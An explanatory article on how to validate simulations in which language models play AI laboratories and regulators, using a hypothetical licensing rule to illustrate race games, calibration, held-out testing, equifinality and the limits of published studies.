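# Validating LLM-agent simulations for AI governance analysis

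## What LLM-agent simulations are and what it means to validate one

An LLM-agent simulation is a computer model of a social or political process in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the people or organisations involved. The researcher gives each model a role, tells it what has happened so far and asks for its next move. Ordinary code then works out the consequences, and the cycle repeats. Some researchers use these simulations to study competition among AI companies and the laws that might govern it. Validating a simulation means gathering evidence that it represents a particular part of the world, called its target system, well enough for a stated purpose.

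Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would require laboratories to get a licence before training an AI model above a certain amount of computing power. A regulator would grant the licence only after safety tests. Analysts want to know whether the rule would slow a race between laboratories, but they can't try it on half the industry and keep the other half as a control group, so they model its effects instead.

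### Four ways to study the licensing rule

A formal game reduces the question to a handful of payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, set up a game for two countries racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one without seeing the other's choice. The winner of the race receives *A* and the loser *B*. At equal pace each has an even chance of winning; if only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Against a cautious rival, accelerating therefore changes a country's expected payoff by

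(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

When this is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. When it is negative, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and the players have to coordinate to reach mutual caution.

The same model can describe laboratories instead of countries, with a licence that reduces an accelerating laboratory's payoff by *L*. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, the head start is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, and without a licence both laboratories race. With *L* = 1.5, a laboratory facing a cautious rival stays cautious, because 2 is less than 1 + 1.5. A laboratory facing a racing rival still races, because the danger is already there and the head start is worth more than the 1.5 it loses to the licence. The race stops for certain only when *L* exceeds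 2, so a weaker licence can make restraint possible without guaranteeing it. The argument and its assumptions fit on a page. One assumption is that the players are identical and all know the stakes.

Other games place the rule differently. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator announces a minimum level of safety investment, then a general-purpose developer invests, then the specialists who build on its work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the conditional risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A licence that limited firms' resources could therefore slow the race but, in some markets, make it more dangerous. Such models are already used to analyse current policy. *Prizes,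 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies one to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

A rule-based agent-based model (ABM) replaces the equations with many actors who follow coded rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error among seven strategies, from over-compliance to open violation, while a regulator audits them. Under clear, machine-readable rules, the share of firms sitting just inside the legal line rose from 0.367 to 0.411, and the model's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Under licensing, the equivalent would be laboratories that train just below the computing threshold. The model's costs and payoffs are assumed rather than taken from a real industry, so it supports only the claim that these behaviours are enough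 to produce the crowding. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies the same method to racing developers. In its simulations, there was less need for regulation when a few developers had far more connections than the rest.

People can also play the laboratories themselves. In tabletop exercises such as Intelligence Rising, participants play states and AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is its facilitators' report on nearly four years of play. A player might split one large training run into two small ones, or seek an exemption on national security grounds, even if no programmer had thought of it. But a session takes hours and needs a group of busy people, so nobody will bring the same group together two hundred times to play half the sessions with the licence and half without.

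An LLM-agent simulation is an attempt to combine open-ended moves with repeated runs. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) is a small example in which language models play users, developers and regulators. The paper lists its omissions, including fierce competition between developers and companies' option to relocate to avoid burdensome rules. Either omission could reverse an answer about licensing.

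### What language models add and what they cost

Before language models, a modeller had to encode every social tendency by hand, including when an agent cooperates, whom it talks to and what it remembers (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*). A language model supplies all of that from a description of the role. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) proposes the name "generative agent-based model" for the result and borrows an account of human choice to explain why it might work. In this account, people act as though they ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may give reasonable answers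 to all three questions. In the licensing case, the simulated laboratories could bargain, publish safety pledges and write pleading letters to the regulator.

One drawback of LLM agents is their opacity. In a rule-based agent-based model (ABM), a reader can find out from the code why a firm moved to the edge of what is legal. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of 35 LLM-agent simulation studies, observes that it is virtually impossible to determine why a language model produces a given output from a given input. Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, think this conflicts with the purpose of agent-based modelling, which is to trace a large pattern back to explicit assumptions. They propose having the language model write the agents' rules before the simulation starts and play no part once it is running.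 In a test on Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, the language model produced a rule under which a household moves when a weighted sum of similar neighbours and nearby vacant plots falls below a threshold. Anyone can read that rule and object to it. However, the design gives up most of the improvisation that made language models attractive, which is a loss for a modeller who wants simulated laboratories to find loopholes. Adornetto et al. (2025), in *Generative Agents in Agent-Based Modeling*, argue for hybrids of rule-based and LLM-based models.

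Language models are also random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One run, meaning one complete execution of the simulation, is therefore weak evidence, and repeating it many times costs money. Larooij and Törnberg give a modest example in which 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025, each run cost about $5, so a thousand runs would cost about $5,000 even with the weakest model on OpenAI's list.

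Companies also revise and retire their models, so a simulation that calls one over the internet may run on a different model next year. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), a study of language models in a simple AI development race, limits each conclusion to the model version, prompt, settings and period of its runs. A regulator who wanted to repeat a licensing study after amending the bill might no longer have access to the original models.

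### One round, step by step

Imagine the licensing simulation with three laboratories and a regulator, each round standing for three months.

The round starts from the state, a record of every laboratory's progress, money, licences and past moves. In the race game of Pham and colleagues, all players receive the same snapshot, and none sees another's choice until everyone has answered. This step can fail through omission or leakage. If the state has no entry for overseas data centres, no laboratory can move its training abroad, and the licence will look more effective than it is. If one laboratory sees a rival's move before choosing its own, the moves are no longer simultaneous.

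Code then turns the state into a prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a typical template for a repeated prisoner's dilemma: a persona, the rules, the payoffs, the history so far, and an instruction to answer in a fixed format with an action and a short reason. The persona instructs the model to study its opponent for "exploitable patterns". If a simulated laboratory with that persona evaded the licence, we would learn nothing about laboratories, because the behaviour came from the prompt.

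The language model replies with text, and errors at this step come from the model itself. It may lose track of the state or invent a rule. Larooij and Törnberg add that models become erratic in situations unlike their training data. A licensing regime for frontier AI is surely such a situation. They also warn of data leakage. Because the training data include the scientific literature, a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may instead repeat published results. For example, simulated agents may enter an arms race simply because the model was trained on the literature about arms races.

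Next, a piece of code called a parser extracts a permitted action from the reply, such as "apply for licence" or "train without one". Pham and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, and found that it followed the requested one-line format in only 32.1% of 685 outputs, although their parser could still recover a value from every one. When a parser does fail, the program typically inserts a fallback action, which alters every later round. Pham and colleagues therefore mark the whole race as contaminated after a single failure. If the fallback in the licensing simulation were "apply for licence", the program would count garbled replies as compliance.

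The engine, which is ordinary code, now updates the state. In the race game, a safe move adds 1.0 to a company's progress and an unsafe move adds 1.5. A licence that turned every unsafe move into a safe one could therefore slow the race by at most a third, whatever the language models write. Engine errors can be bugs or bad assumptions. Larooij and Törnberg note that some published findings of older agent-based models turned out to be the result of software faults. One check on the assumptions is a rule-based baseline, which is the same simulation with simple coded rules in place of the language models. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of 300 firms adopting AI, includes one. If both versions produce the same result, it probably comes from the engine.

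When an agent attempts something whose outcome isn't coded in advance, such as a laboratory asking the defence ministry to adopt its training run as a military project, an adjudicator has to decide whether it succeeds. In Concordia, a software library built by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the adjudicator is a language model called the Game Master, after the narrator in games like Dungeons and Dragons. It determines the effects of attempted actions, resolves clashes between players, tracks chosen variables such as money, and rejects invalid moves. The danger is that its rulings can determine the study's result. If it grants every request for an exemption, a licence requirement will fail largely regardless of the laboratories' strategies. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), in which language models play government institutions, keeps the Game Master strictly reactive. It doesn't introduce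 corruption or change any agent's decision, and it intervenes only to stop one agent from forcing another to act.

The last element is the outcome measure, the number used to judge whether the race slowed. It could be the months until the first laboratory reaches some level of capability, or the count of training runs above the threshold. The count would fall if laboratories kept their training runs just below the threshold, even if they hadn't slowed down. An early version of Xufeng He's model had a related problem. Clearer rules could produce apparent crowding at the legal line merely because the measurement had become less noisy, even though conduct hadn't changed. The published version measures conduct and signal separately. Where the outcome is a matter of judgement, such as whether an official behaved corruptly, researchers often have another language model score the transcripts, which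 adds that model's errors.

### Verification, calibration and validation

The standard vocabulary for checking simulations is older than language models. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) defines verification as making sure that the program and its implementation are correct. To verify the licensing simulation, a tester can submit an unlicensed training run above the threshold and confirm that the engine refuses it or applies the penalty. The tester can also set the threshold impossibly high and check that the results match those of a world without licensing, apart from chance variation. Passing these tests does not show that the simulated laboratories behave like real ones.

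Calibration sets the simulation's parameters so that its output fits known data. For example, one might adjust the speed of progress until the version without a licence reproduces the intervals between major model releases in recent years. Those intervals can then no longer serve as an independent test. Few researchers calibrate in this way. Larooij and Törnberg found that nearly all the studies in their review used off-the-shelf language models, so "calibration" meant rewording prompts, generally until the behaviour looked more plausible.

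Face validity is plausibility to a knowledgeable reader. A former licensing official might read the transcripts and judge that the laboratories' letters and delays seem realistic. This check is useful as a first filter because it can catch implausible simulations early, but it is weak evidence because language models are best at producing fluent, plausible text. Still, 15 of the 35 studies relied only on such subjective judgements. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that compares simulated policy actors with the public record, gives an example of a plausible but inaccurate result. Its agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership to supply computing power to a US research programme. Both firms did commit resources to it, but the record contains no deal between the two. Six firms had made parallel commitments to a federal programme, which the simulation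 misrepresented as a bilateral deal.

Operational validity is the most demanding kind. Sargent defines it as output accurate enough for the model's intended purpose across the range of conditions in which it is meant to be used. He advises setting the required accuracy before building the model or very early on. For the licence, that might mean predicting the delay to within three months in a market of three to six laboratories. The standard can be higher or lower depending on the purpose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI benchmarks, aims only to reveal the pathways by which a policy acts, and Ye and colleagues likewise ask less of an exploratory probe than of a claim about policy. Validity is also specific to each question, so a simulation that predicts the delay well may be useless for predicting whether licensing drives small laboratories out of business.

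Establishing full operational validity would require comparing the simulated delay with a real one. Sargent says that if the system does not exist yet, nobody can run experiments on it, so a theory of how it will work remains a proposal.

### Why AI governance offers so little to test against

Traffic engineers simulate unbuilt roads, but they can test their models against thousands of existing ones. In AI governance, there is only one real case to compare with a distribution of simulated outcomes. There are also very few actors, because training frontier models takes so much computing power that only a handful of organisations can do it. Individual oddities mostly cancel out in a simulation of a million commuters, but with four or five laboratories, one chief executive's temper can decide the result.

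There are also few comparable past cases to test a simulation against. Le and colleagues searched 82,967 bills from six US Congresses and found 558 that concerned AI, of which 14 became law. A forecaster could have been right about 97% of the time by predicting that every bill would fail, without understanding any of them. Testing on bills too recent to be in the language model's training data is difficult because most failures take a long time to confirm. A bill that passes does so on a known day, but one that fails usually stays pending until its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. By then, newer models may have been trained on text about it. Le and colleagues found only three failures that were both settled and recent enough: a vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. They have stored 68 predictions about pending measures and will score them once the current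 Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

Many of the decisions that matter are secret. Public records capture lobbying, lawsuits and official statements much better than private negotiation, as Le and colleagues acknowledge of their own data, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that private laboratories train their frontier models in considerable secrecy. If a laboratory postpones a training run in the year a licence takes effect, outsiders may never learn whether the cause was the licence, a shortage of chips or a disappointing experiment. A simulation that gave the wrong reason would fit the public facts just as well as one that gave the right reason.

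The behavior a simulation has to match also changes over time. Le and colleagues put the growth of computing power in frontier training at roughly tenfold a year, and they describe rules for AI as often obsolete on arrival. At that rate, a licensing threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would, two years later, cover every run at least a hundredth the size of the largest at that time. Data on how laboratories behaved in the first year, when the rule bound one or two of them, would be weak evidence of behavior in the third, when it might bind dozens of firms that had never dealt with the regulator.

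## How the intended claim sets the evidence required

The shortage of test data matters more for some uses of a simulation than for others. A regulator who wants to know how many months a licence would delay the next frontier model needs past cases to check the forecast against. A drafter who only wants to find loopholes in a bill does not need them, because a lawyer can confirm a loophole by reading the text.

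### Seven purposes of a model

Researchers in social simulation distinguish seven purposes for a model, each with its own typical failures.

| Purpose | What it would mean for the licensing simulation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipating data the modeller doesn't have yet, such as the length of the delay, accurately enough to be useful | The model fits past data but misses new data, or nobody knows under what conditions it works |
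| Explanation | Tracing a possible causal chain from a rule to a known outcome, such as a slowdown that followed an earlier rule | The fit depends on special parameter values or a hidden assumption, or another mechanism fits equally well |
| Description | Recording what mattered in one particular case, such as a regulator's first year | Readers generalise from the one case, or the modeller includes only what is easy to code |
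| Theoretical exposition | Working out how a set of assumed mechanisms behaves in general | A bug or a narrow range of settings produces the result, or readers take it for a finding about the world |
| Illustration | Making an idea clear with an example, such as one way a licence could backfire | Readers mistake a possibility for a likelihood |
| Analogy | Using the simulated race as an informal way of thinking about some other problem | A helpful way of thinking passes for evidence |
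| Social learning | Helping regulators and laboratories build a shared picture of the problem | The most powerful participants shape the model, or the group trusts it because its members built it |

Only the first three make claims about observed events. The others concern ideas, so they need less evidence. For example, Schelling's model of segregation showed that a city can become sharply segregated even if households want only about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. This refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. But the model could not show what caused the segregation in Chicago, where strong prejudice may well have been responsible.

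A model that passes the test for one purpose can fail the test for another. To explain past events, a modeller adjusts the model until it reproduces them, which fits it to chance features of that period as well as lasting patterns. Forecasts need only the lasting patterns, so the model has to succeed several times at predicting data the modeller did not know before anyone relies on its forecasts.

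People often use a model without first settling what claim it is meant to support. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a computer model in which delayed feedback between population, industry and resources led to collapse. Their book said that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also called the model developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers. Many readers took the model as a forecast and criticised it as one. Modellers in the Cévennes National Park in southern France were more careful. When farmers who had played a role-playing game about pine trees spreading into their pastures asked to use the model behind it to plan their real land management, the modellers built a new version with finer spatial detail. A legislative committee that has just watched a convincing simulated AI race may likewise want to use the simulation to plan real policy, which would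 require more evidence than a demonstration does.

### One licensing result, three claims

Ye and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for LLM-agent simulations, with three categories. An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis or shows a possible dynamic. A mechanism claim explains why an outcome occurs. A policy or intervention claim evaluates an action people might take. The required robustness, meaning how well the finding holds when the design changes, rises from the first category to the third. It also rises with the stakes and with how open-ended the simulation is.

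Suppose researchers run the licensing simulation 50 times without the licence and 50 times with it, and the share of unsafe moves falls from 60% to 40%.

"Licensing reduces unsafe development in the simulation" is an exploratory claim. The researchers have to show that the code works and that the effect is larger than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues would also want some evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. The claim needs no data on real laboratories, because it isn't about them. However, people summarising the study can easily drop the words "in the simulation".

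"It does so by removing the reward for being first" is a mechanism claim, and the 20-point fall is not enough to support it. A licence could remove that reward if, for example, the safety tests took long enough for rivals to catch up. But a licence could also deter acceleration without removing the reward. In the formal game of the previous section, it put a cost *L* on accelerating and left the winner's advantage, *A* − *B*, unchanged. The difference matters to the bill's drafters. If the cost deters laboratories, a fine might work just as well. If the waiting period deters them, an amendment that speeds up the tests would defeat the law.

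The researchers can test the mechanism by removing the reward and rerunning the simulation with equal payoffs for winner and loser, once with the licence and once without. If the claim is right, unsafe moves should fall to about 40% even without the licence, and adding the licence should make little difference. They also need a placebo, in which the prompts mention a licence but the engine grants every application instantly and at no cost. If unsafe moves fall to 45% under the placebo, 15 points of the 20-point drop come from just mentioning regulation, which may prompt a language model to behave responsibly. Asking the agents why they slowed down cannot replace these tests. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object to studies that treat a model's account of its own decisions as evidence about real social dynamics.

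Even a successful test would establish the mechanism only inside the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg note that agent-based models offer sufficient but not necessary explanations, since several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. To extend the claim to real laboratories, the researchers would need evidence from outside the simulation that the laboratories are racing for the advantage of being first and not, for instance, because their investors expect a new model every few months.

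The policy claim "enact licensing" assumes that the effect would occur outside the simulation, that it would be large enough to matter, that it would justify the delayed benefits and lost competition, and that no alternative, such as stricter liability, would do better. The first two assumptions are predictions. The third is partly a value judgement, which no number of runs can settle. Testing the fourth requires simulating the alternatives with the same care. Ye and colleagues reserve their strictest audit for policy claims because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions. But even a perfect audit would show only that the result is stable. A stable result could still be wrong, because many language models learn from much the same text and could share the same mistakes about laboratories.

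### How well published studies match evidence to purpose

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed whether researchers validate what they make claims about. On 27 March 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 209 papers. They also checked the reference lists of relevant papers. They kept only studies in which several LLM agents interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour rather than just complete tasks. This left 35 studies. One person did all the coding, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have agreed.

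Subjective assessment was the main method in 22 of the studies and the only method in 15 of those. This category includes people or language models rating whether a conversation is believable, with the models sometimes rating their own output. It also includes loose comparisons with familiar social patterns, such as the formation of echo chambers, so the 15 studies did not necessarily test only whether their agents seemed human. However, a match with a familiar pattern is weak evidence because of the risk of data leakage.

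Roughly half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based modelling. But their review reports that several studies compared the wrong thing. It doesn't count them, so we don't know how common the mistake is. If a simulation is meant to show how a social media algorithm affects its users, realistic posts are weak evidence. Researchers should compare how simulated and real users share material and form connections. In the licensing case, the equivalent mistake would be to check that a simulated laboratory writes convincing letters to the regulator when the claim is about how much computing power it uses. The review also finds that most of the studies relied on a single run.

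Wu and colleagues found somewhat better practice in their review of 21 studies that came from leading AI conferences or had many citations. Fourteen compared the simulation with some human or observational benchmark, and 20 varied at least one feature of the design, though nine of these did so only partially. Most claims were also modest, and 18 papers made only qualitative statements about groups. The two reviews differ partly because they selected different papers, and varying one prompt is an easy standard to meet. Wu and colleagues also found overstatement, including one paper that described its simulated stock market as realistic without comparing it to a real one.

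### What AI governance simulations claim

Published simulations of AI governance cover most of this range. Xufeng He's model of firms under audit, which uses assumed costs and payoffs, is a theoretical exposition. The forecasts that Le and colleagues have stored are predictions in the full sense, because nobody knew the outcomes when the forecasts were made.

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which two parties choose AI models to negotiate for them while a regulator sets the rules. Earlier theory had established that adding new strategies to a market can cause trouble for a regulator. The study examines whether independently developed language models cause such trouble often enough to matter. Because the language models are the target system rather than stand-ins for people, the researchers don't need to show that the agents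 behave like humans, but they do need to show that the test market resembles those in which companies will use such agents. According to the paper, the ideal evidence would be logs of real transactions, together with a record of what would have happened without each new model.

*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) uses coded rules instead of language models. It compares five policies for the AI market, including subsidies for open-source models, a tax and a cap on market share, with 100 runs of each. This is a comparison of interventions. Ranking the policies for real use would be a policy claim, and the evidence for that is thin. The paper calls its calibration "stylized", meaning that the direction and relative size of key parameters match known facts. For instance, the cap is set at 35% because several jurisdictions use a similar threshold for market dominance. This makes the simulated policy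 realistic but doesn't show whether simulated companies respond to it as real ones would. Running each policy 100 times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't address this problem.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, from August 2026, is the clearest case of a paper concluding more than its evidence supports. Its 300 simulated firms decide over 300 days whether to adopt AI tools, which sometimes fail and cause losses. Firms can insure against those losses in one version of the simulation but not in the other. Both versions were run with the same three random seeds and a single small language model, Qwen3-8B. With insurance, 84.38% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 74.97% without. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 per run with insurance and 4.33 without, or 4 and 13 in total across the three runs.

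Part of the gain in adoption comes from the code. A firm adopts AI only if the language model gives adoption a score above a threshold, which the engine calculates and shows to the model. Without insurance, the engine counts adoption by a firm's neighbours at only 80% of its actual level, which usually raises the threshold. With insurance, the discount is smaller, and the engine also subtracts a small amount for confidence. For a firm on day 144 with half its neighbours using AI, 80% of its neighbours insured and no recent claims, the formulas put the threshold about 0.04 lower than in the version without insurance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The engine also reduces a firm's "panic" when it has insurance, and panic among its neighbours raises the threshold. The simulation can't be evidence that insurance reassures real firms in this way, though it may well do so, because the researchers built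 that assumption into the code. They tested 14 changes to other settings, and insurance increased adoption in every one, but they did not try setting these terms to zero.

The fall in bankruptcies also depends on the design. The engine pays claims before it checks whether a firm has run out of money, so no firm fails while waiting for its insurer. AI failures are identical with and without insurance, so the simulation could not have detected moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. This is one of the main ways insurance might do harm. When coded rules replaced the language model's decisions, only 41% of firms ended up insured, against 82%, and bankruptcies averaged 4.67 even with insurance available. That is slightly more than in the language-model version without insurance. The published comparison has no uninsured run with coded rules, so it can't show whether insurance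 helps rule-following firms.

Some of the study's validation is really verification, such as a test confirming that each firm sees only three of the four AI vendors, a limit that the program imposes. Other tests are more informative, such as a check that large firms adopt AI more than small ones, as official European statistics suggest. An appendix describes the insurance model as a "controlled proof of concept", lists most of these limits, and warns that the results don't show every AI insurance scheme to be beneficial. That fairly describes an exploratory probe, but the abstract makes a mechanism claim. It says the analysis demonstrates that insurance reduces firms' exposure and thereby speeds up adoption. Someone deciding whether to subsidise AI insurance is more likely to read the abstract than the appendix.

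### Should these simulations only generate hypotheses?

Some researchers would limit all such simulations to exploratory use. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for more ambitious uses in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a test on 70 survey experiments with representative US samples, in which GPT-4's predictions closely tracked the measured effects. They identify five obstacles: too little diversity among simulated people, bias in portraying particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be tackled with methods such as further training on social science data and prompts that include long interviews. For now they recommend the method only for pilot and exploratory studies, so they disagree with the sceptics mostly about its future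 use.

Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but they don't necessarily imitate people better. Anthis and colleagues themselves observe that training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it less like the people it is supposed to simulate.

The sceptics' most worrying figures concern false positives. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) cites a test on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If a model with both rates were used to screen 100 proposed measures, 20 of which would work, it would pass about 16 of those 20 and 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the measures it passed would work, which is no better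 than choosing at random. This is a worst case, because the two figures may come from different models and some effects that the human studies missed may be real.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a language model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. They argue that this can't support a confirmatory claim, because good agreement in the first setting doesn't rule out systematic error in the second. In "simulate-then-validate", researchers use the simulation to choose which hypotheses to test on people, so false positives waste time and money but don't become findings. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated preferences can differ materially from human ones even when the models remain useful for generating hypotheses.

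Hullman and colleagues allow stronger claims if researchers correct the simulation with human data. Suppose a language model estimates that 60% of a large population would comply with a rule. In a smaller sample of real people, the model predicted that 62% would comply, but only 50% did. The simplest correction subtracts this 12-point error from the population estimate, giving 48%. The method works when the people in the sample represent the population of interest. Researchers can feasibly get such a sample for a survey of voters, but none exists for a handful of AI laboratories facing a law that hasn't been passed yet.

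Ye and colleagues reject a blanket restriction. They note that researchers already use LLM simulations to evaluate policies on epidemics and social media. They argue that a finding that holds across changes of model, prompt and design deserves more weight than one that doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from people. This is a reasonable way to rank simulations, but it doesn't establish whether the best one is good enough for a legislator to rely on. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) narrows the question by checking agents against one replicated human finding at a time. Analysts might then trust an agent population to simulate how people respond to deadlines, for example, but not how they respond to threats.

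The sceptics have the better case on claims about how real AI laboratories would respond to a new law. "Simulate-then-validate" depends on validation being possible, and often it isn't, at least until the law is in force. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that these simulations can yet contribute theory or empirical findings, but they still see a place for them in early theorising and in trying out ideas quickly.

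*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to test drafts of behavioural studies. It looks only at where the personas disagree, since disagreement may mean that a question is unclear, and never treats a single persona's answer as authoritative. Drafters could do the same with a licensing bill. If some simulated laboratories count two linked training runs as one and others count them separately, the bill's definition of a training run probably needs work, regardless of what real laboratories would do.

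## Testing a simulation against data, and how earlier social simulations failed

A claim about how real laboratories will behave has to be tested against data on how they have behaved. Agent-based modellers have worked on this kind of testing for decades. *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Collins, Koehler and Lynch, 2024) reviews nine methods that can help and notes that no single approach is universally accepted. Four of the main options are calibration with held-out data, matching several patterns at once, independent re-implementation and predicting new data. They catch different mistakes, so a simulation can pass one test and fail another.

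### Calibration with held-out data

Modellers usually calibrate a simulation on one part of the historical record and test it on the rest, to avoid fitting it to chance events.

Suppose that a laboratory's major releases came 12, 10, 9, 7 and 6 months apart. The modeller calibrates two versions of a simulation on the first three intervals and holds out the last two. In the first version, the laboratory works at a steady pace, and the closest fit is an interval of about 10.3 months. In the second, each interval is 15% shorter than the one before, which gives 12, 10.2 and 8.7 months. The modeller then runs both versions forward without changing their settings. The steady version still produces 10.3 months, which is more than three months too long for the first held-out interval and more than four for the second. The accelerating version produces 7.4 and 6.3 months, which are close to the actual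 intervals, so the modeller keeps it. A version with a separate setting for each interval would have fitted the first three perfectly but given no prediction for the next two.

The held-out data can be used only once, because if the modeller looks at the result, changes the simulation and tries again, the last two intervals become calibration data too. Tesfatsion's online guide for modellers, *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, separates descriptive output validation (agreement with the data used to build the model) from predictive output validation (agreement with withheld or later data). Tesfatsion also asks whether the inputs are realistic and whether the simulated processes respect basic constraints such as accounting identities. For example, a simulated laboratory shouldn't be able to spend money it doesn't have, even if its release dates match the data well.

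Testing a simulation on held-out data can show that it has fitted noise, but not that it will stay accurate when the world changes. Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to keep it adequate* that accuracy in observed situations carries over to new ones only if both belong to the same statistical population. Their example of a break is climate change, which alters the relationship between what farmers do and what they earn. A licensing law would be a deliberate break of the same kind, so a regulator couldn't infer the simulation's accuracy after the law from even a perfect score on earlier releases. Troost and colleagues argue that old data can still help rule out one of two versions of a mechanism if they would have behaved differently in the past. The forecast then depends on the remaining mechanism being right, and the past score no longer measures the forecast's accuracy.

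A good fit may also have little to do with the agents' behaviour. Artificial Anasazi simulates farming households in Long House Valley, in the American Southwest, from AD 800 to 1350. The households grow and store maize, split when children start families, and look for new land. After calibration, the simulated number of households followed the archaeological estimates, and the model became a well-known example of a simulation that reproduces history. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (Janssen, 2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much cruder one, in which the population equals the number of households that the land could feed. The agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. The good fit depended on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity. One of the calibrated parameters multiplies every harvest. Its default value is 1 and its best-fitting value is 0.56,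 which reduces harvests to little more than half their default size.

The model did fit the data, but its fit was mostly evidence about maize. A comparable baseline for the licensing simulation would have laboratories with no strategy, which always train the largest model their chips allow. If that baseline tracked past releases nearly as well as the full simulation, the full simulation's fit would be evidence about chip supply and very little evidence about how laboratories make decisions.

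### Two explanations for one fall in safety spending

Even when the agents' decisions do drive the result, the data may fit more than one explanation of those decisions. Suppose the share of laboratories' research budgets spent on safety fell from 20% to 10% over two years. Over the same period, the leading laboratory's advantage over its rivals shrank from 12 months to 2, and the number of detailed technical reports each laboratory published fell from three a year to one.

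One team of modellers thinks that close competition caused the fall in safety spending. In its simulation, laboratories spend 8% of their budgets on safety, plus one percentage point for every month of the leader's advantage. A 12-month lead at the start gives 8 + 12 = 20%, and a 2-month lead at the end gives 8 + 2 = 10%. Another team thinks that secrecy caused the fall, because laboratories that can't see their rivals' work assume the worst and hurry. Its simulated laboratories spend 5%, plus five points for every report a rival publishes in a year. Three reports at the start give 5 + 15 = 20%, and one at the end gives 5 + 5 = 10%. Both simulations reproduce the fall exactly.

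A legislator then proposes requiring every laboratory to publish three detailed reports a year. In the secrecy simulation, safety spending returns to 20%. In the competition simulation, the reports help the followers close the two-month gap, and safety spending drops to 8%. The team with the secrecy simulation should therefore support the bill and the other team should oppose it, but the spending data give no reason to prefer either simulation.

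Modellers call this problem equifinality, a term Troost and colleagues apply to candidates that can't be distinguished using the available data. In the invented case, this happens because secrecy and competition grew at the same time. If the reports had stopped a year before the gap closed, the timing of the cuts would have shown which explanation was right. The problem is worse when two mechanisms imply the same behaviour in every situation on record, because more data from those situations can't help.

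Pattern-oriented modelling is meant to reduce the number of explanations that fit the data. Troost and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard in ecology. The modeller collects several patterns from different levels of the system, rather than fitting one headline number, and rejects any version of the model that fails to reproduce all of them. Each pattern can be a weak test on its own. If a wrong version has a one-in-three chance of matching any single pattern, it has a 1-in-81 chance of matching four, assuming the patterns are independent. They seldom are, so the real gain is smaller.

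The choice of patterns matters more than their number. Total safety spending, safety spending per employee and the number of safety papers would all fall under either explanation. A more useful pattern would be the safety budget of a laboratory that pulled further ahead while its rivals stopped publishing. If competition caused the fall, that laboratory should have protected its budget, but if secrecy did, it should have cut the budget like everyone else. This kind of test can rule out a mechanism that reproduces the total for the wrong reason, but not one that nobody thought to include, such as a shortage of safety researchers.

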